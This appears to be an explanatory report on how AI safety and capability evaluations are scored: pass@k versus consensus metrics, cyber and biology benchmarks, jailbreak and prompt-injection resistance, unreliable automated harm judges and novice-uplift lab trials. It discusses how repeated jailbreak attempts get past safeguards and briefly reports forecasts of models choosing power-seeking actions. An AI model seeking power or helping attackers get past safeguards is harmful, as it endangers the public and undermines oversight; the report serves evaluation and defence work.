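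Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose harmful actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice scenarios. They varied the role that the instructions assigned to the model, such as health assistant. Across individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of five percentage points. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice. But if a released model did take such actions, those actions could do harm without anyone selecting them, so the chance of at least one harmful action would be the right measure even without an attacker.

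### What developers report

A percentage in a system card can describe very different attackers, depending on the metric. Reports from 2025 gave pass@1, pass@12 for cybersecurity exercises, and the consensus of 32 answers for biology questions. The choice matters, for example, when a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 20%.

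| Figure | Result on this question | Attacker it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 30% | Gets one attempt, or can't choose among several |
| pass@12 | 99% | Makes 12 attempts and recognizes a success |
| Consensus of 32 | about 10% | Can't recognize a correct answer, but can count votes |

Pass@12 suits an attacker who can see whether he has broken into a system. A consensus score better fits a beginner with a biology question and no laboratory to test the answer, but it can miss correct answers that someone with more expertise could pick out.

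Recent system cards use other figures. OpenAI has stopped using two older cyber tests because its models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. These are some of the results on its GPT-6 Astra card, with those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Figure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench, analyzing programs without their source code | Solved in at least one of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
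| CyScenarioBench, long attacks | Solved at least once | 60% | 90% |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |

On CyScenarioBench, the share of challenges solved at least once rose by half, while the average success rate more than doubled. The improvement therefore matters most to an attacker who can't risk many failures, because one who can keep retrying could already have solved most of these challenges with the older model.

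Developers also score the same benchmark differently. On ExploitBench, a model earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, and OpenAI combines the milestones from five attempts. If one attempt reaches six milestones and another reaches five different ones, the combined score is 11 of 16. An attacker could reach all 11 only by carrying progress from one attempt to the next. Taking full control of the program in any attempt earns all 16.

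Anthropic has reported the best stage reached in three trials on each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, along with the average over all trials and the amount spent. The best result is relevant to an attacker who can retry, the average to one who can't, and the spending to both. A best-of-three result and a best-of-five result are not directly comparable, even on the same flaws.

More reports now include costs. Irregular notes that OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

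#### Biology and refusals

For several biology tests, the GPT-6 Astra card gives ordinary accuracy and a second figure that counts refusals as correct answers. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, ordinary accuracy was 63.3% and the adjusted figure was 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and six wrong answers.

An attacker would reach the adjusted figure by getting past every refusal and receiving a correct answer each time, so OpenAI treats it as an upper bound on performance. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, excludes refused questions instead. On these 60 questions, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Neither adjustment measures what someone could achieve by asking repeatedly and choosing among the answers.

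#### Attacks on the safeguards

OpenAI also measures how well GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to talk it into giving harmful help. In one test, the model passes only if it withholds such help in all n attempts. The failure rate is therefore the attacker's coverage, provided that the attacker can recognize harmful help.

Averages over single attempts look more reassuring. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it through malicious instructions in outside content, such as a web page. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a few attacks may account for most of the successes, so repeating one of the others might achieve nothing.

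Tests of hacking ability often run with safeguards off, but most attackers have to get past them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The public can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A result for Mythos shows what the underlying model can do, but not how often an attacker using Fable would succeed.

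Suppose safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the model succeeds in half of the rest. Each attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success, and 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. But if each failure carries a 5% chance that the developer bans the attacker, and he can't open another account, his chance of ever succeeding falls to 9%. Noticing repeated attempts can therefore protect the public even when the safeguards sometimes fail.

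Safeguards can also get weaker from one model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models less resistant to such attacks and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

AISI asks evaluators to publish the limits they place on tokens, turns, time and cost. If they also published the number of attempts and successes on each task, readers could calculate the figure relevant to the attacker they have in mind. For example, three successes in 20 attempts, at $10 per attempt, give a pass@1 of 15%, a pass@10 of 89% and a cost per success of about $67.

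## Audits of automated judges of harmful answers

When researchers test whether a model will help with harmful requests, they need to determine which of its answers are harmful. A hacking test can have a clear result, such as a retrieved secret, but written instructions have to be read and judged. There can be thousands of answers, so researchers usually have an AI judge do this.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Tests that sample many answers usually count a jailbreak as successful if an automated judge flags any one of them, so every extra sample is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags one answer in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm on a request is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 10,000. A test with 10,000 samples per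 request would therefore count almost every jailbreak as successful, even though none worked.

### Checking the flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared an AI judge's flags with human ratings. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods of getting past refusals, one of which tried each request up to 10,000 times. The judge scored the answers, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful.

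The researchers then tested four other judges against these ratings. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On answers to unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Changing the passing score would not have helped much. With another judge, a harmful answer from the Llama model outscored a harmless one only 48–64% of the time, depending on the method.

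Agreement among the judges did not reliably mean that they were right. If p is the share of judges that flag an answer, the researchers measured agreement as

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1−p) log₂(1−p)

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 if they all agree, 0 if they split evenly and about 0.19 if they split three to one. On several requests, average agreement was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong. They shared many of their errors, as judges of mathematics do. When three judges had misjudged an answer, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time.

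### Correcting the success rate

To allow for false alarms, the researchers multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision, which here is the share of flagged answers that are harmful:

corrected success rate = share of requests with a flagged answer × precision

The correction can reverse the ranking of methods. A method that gets a flagged answer on 90% of requests with 20% precision has a corrected rate of 18%, while one that gets a flagged answer on 50% of requests with 60% precision has a corrected rate of 30%. In the paper's main example, the method that sampled most had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one.

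The corrected rate describes an attacker who picks one flagged answer at random. Suppose a request has ten flagged answers, each with an independent 20% chance of being harmful. A random pick is harmful 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten is harmful is 89%. An attacker who can recognize a harmful answer would do much better than the corrected rate suggests. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that a jailbreak worked, though this helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake.

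### Why the judges did so badly

The audit included only answers that a first judge had classified as harmful. This filter removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. Suppose a judge classifies 1,000 answers, of which 900 are obvious refusals. If it gets all of those right and half of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95%. The near-chance results therefore apply to the difficult cases, not to everything a model writes. The filter also removed any harmful answers that the first judge missed, so the audit could show that reported success rates were too high but not that they were too low.

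The paper gives conflicting figures for the first judge's precision. It reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. Either the percentages or the counts are swapped. The paper also says that each rating from 1 to 5 had fewer answers than the one before. If so, the three harmful ratings make up at most 60% of the answers, which rules out 78%. The first judge's flags were therefore probably right only about 22% of the time in this sample, which mixes several models and methods.

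Another comparison gave much better results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on two sets of answers that people had labeled. The first set had 400 answers, including refusals. The second had 330 answers, including 73 successful jailbreaks but no refusals. The best evaluator, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was right 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. It wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successful.

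Accuracy made some of the other evaluators look better than they were. One was right 85.5% of the time on the second set, but labeling every jailbreak attempt a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Only 64.7% of the answers that evaluator flagged were successful jailbreaks.

Both studies tested the HarmBench classifier, which was right 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set. Since the classifier was the same, the large difference from the audit's result must come mainly from the answers and how people labeled them. Mu cautions that each set came from the developers of one of the six evaluators, though the same evaluator ranked first on both.

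Even a good evaluator can have low precision when harmful answers are rare. On the second set, the best evaluator flagged about 92% of the successful jailbreaks and 3.9% of the failed ones. If only 1% of the answers had been harmful, about 19% of its flags would have been correct. A test that draws thousands of samples to find a rare harmful answer can easily have the same problem.

### Answers that are harmful in tone only

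The audit's human raters judged whether the model had complied, not whether its answer would work, so they could rate malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. The corrected success rates may therefore still overstate how much usable help an attacker would get. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which many supposed jailbreaks produced false or useless instructions, and judges responded more to malicious wording than to real harmful knowledge.

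Jailbreaking a model can also make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and found that jailbreaking them lowered accuracy by up to 92%. This is another reason to treat OpenAI's biology scores as an upper bound when they count refusals as correct.

### An attacker who cannot check the answers

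An attacker who can reliably check answers only through slow or expensive real-world trials has to decide which answers are worth trying, unlike someone breaking into a computer.

Suppose an answer works with probability p, and the attacker has an imperfect way to screen answers before trying them. As before, t and f are its true and false acceptance rates. The average number of trials per success is 1 divided by the precision, or

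trials per success = 1 + (1−p)f / (pt)

If 1% of answers work, t is 90% and f is 10%, the attacker would need 12 trials on average, compared with 100 without screening. The table shows how strongly the number of trials depends on the false acceptance rate, assuming the attacker can draw as many samples as needed and trials are independent.

| Screening | Samples per success | Trials per success | Chance of success in five trials |
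| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| t = 90%, f = 10% | 111 | 12 | 35% |
| t = 90%, f = 1% | 111 | 2.1 | 96% |
| Perfect | 100 | 1 | 100% |

Screening slightly increases the number of samples needed, because it rejects some answers that would have worked, but it greatly reduces the number of trials. With 1,000 samples, coverage is almost 100% in every row, so it is a poor guide to whether an attacker limited to five trials would succeed.

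A model can help such an attacker by screening answers as well as by writing them. In this example, reducing f from 10% to 1% raises the chance of success in five trials from 35% to 96%, even if the model writes no better answers. An evaluation that tests only what a model can write would miss this improvement. But if the plausible wrong answers all contain the same mistake, repeated trials will tend to fail together, and the table will overstate the attacker's chance of success.

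### Laboratory work

Laboratory biology resembles this example more than hacking does, because an error in a plan may not show up until someone has done the experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan routine molecular biology. According to the paper, mistakes in this work often surface only after days or weeks. A simulator checked the plans for 50 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's plans passed 27% of the time on a single attempt, but the model solved 72% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. A scientist who picked one of the ten plans at random would still succeed only 27% of the time.

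The ability to select can also change which model is most useful. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19.0% on a single attempt, compared with 16.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but within ten attempts Sol solved 33 tasks and Opus solved 29.

Failed plans can be hard to spot because most of their content is correct. On a separate design task, 38 of 39 submissions got the four main components right, but none included a control the experiment needed. A reader who checked only what the submissions included could easily approve them.

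#### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest controlled trial in a physical laboratory of how much AI helps novices. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They spent eight weeks on tasks that modeled parts of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

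The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and generally got further through the steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

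The result was still surprising because models had done so well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to recognize a wrong answer or ask a better question, as an expert can. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this.

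Lack of practical skill is another possible explanation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than lack of knowledge does.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence that bad advice also mattered. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND, they reviewed the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. Participants first had to choose the right materials, which they could have done entirely on a computer.

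| Stage | Participants in the AI group |
| --- | --- |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right materials, sometimes among others | 56 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted the 56 as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. In this report's terms, coverage was 93%, but only 55% of participants selected the right materials. Of the 29 whose choices could have worked, 41% succeeded, so the practical work was less of a barrier than it had seemed. Some of those who used the wrong materials might have failed at the practical stage even with the right ones.

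The models in the trial dated from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models handle poor prompts better and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, so a new trial might show that AI helps novices more.

AI made a much clearer difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that access to several models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But on most of the benchmarks that allowed a comparison, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI, in one case by 60.5% to 42.2%. The novices thus often failed to get or use the best answers available to them.

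The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35% of the time. Most of the AI group tried to verify the models' answers. Even so, an attacker who went ahead whenever he felt certain would often be wrong.

Other laboratory trials have been too small to settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one trial with eight participants that found no evidence of a benefit and another with ten that found a trend in favor of AI.

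### Overstating and understating the danger

Coverage overstates what an attacker who selects poorly could achieve. A weak grader can also make a model appear to have a capability it lacks, or hide one it has. Measured success is the share of all answers that the grader accepts, or pt + (1−p)f, where p is the share of answers that actually succeed, t is the share of those that the grader accepts, and f is the share of the remaining answers that it accepts.

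If a model is right 1% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, measured success is 10.8%, almost eleven times the true rate. If the model is right 60% of the time, but the grader accepts only half of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones, measured success is 32%. A grader could reject that many correct answers if its checklist left out an unusual approach that works.

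An evaluator who knows t and f can correct for them:

p = (measured success − f) / (t − f)

But when success is rare, a small error in f can determine whether the corrected estimate shows a dangerous capability or none. With measured success of 10.8% and t of 90%, the formula gives p = 1% if f is 10%, about 2.2% if f is 9%, and zero if f is 10.8%.

Developers still sometimes rely on graders with unknown error rates. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or another model, Kimi K3, to write plans for a hypothetical biological threat. Reflection assessed the plans against 14 criteria, without laboratory tests, and acknowledges that the trial could not show whether the plans would work. It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help. This is too strong because a small trial can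 easily miss a real effect and Reflection's results included a significant outlier.

Evaluators could measure t and f by having experts check a random sample of the grader's decisions, using laboratory tests where these are safe. The sample needs to include answers the grader rejected. The jailbreak audit checked only accepted answers, so it could not reveal a capability that the grader missed.
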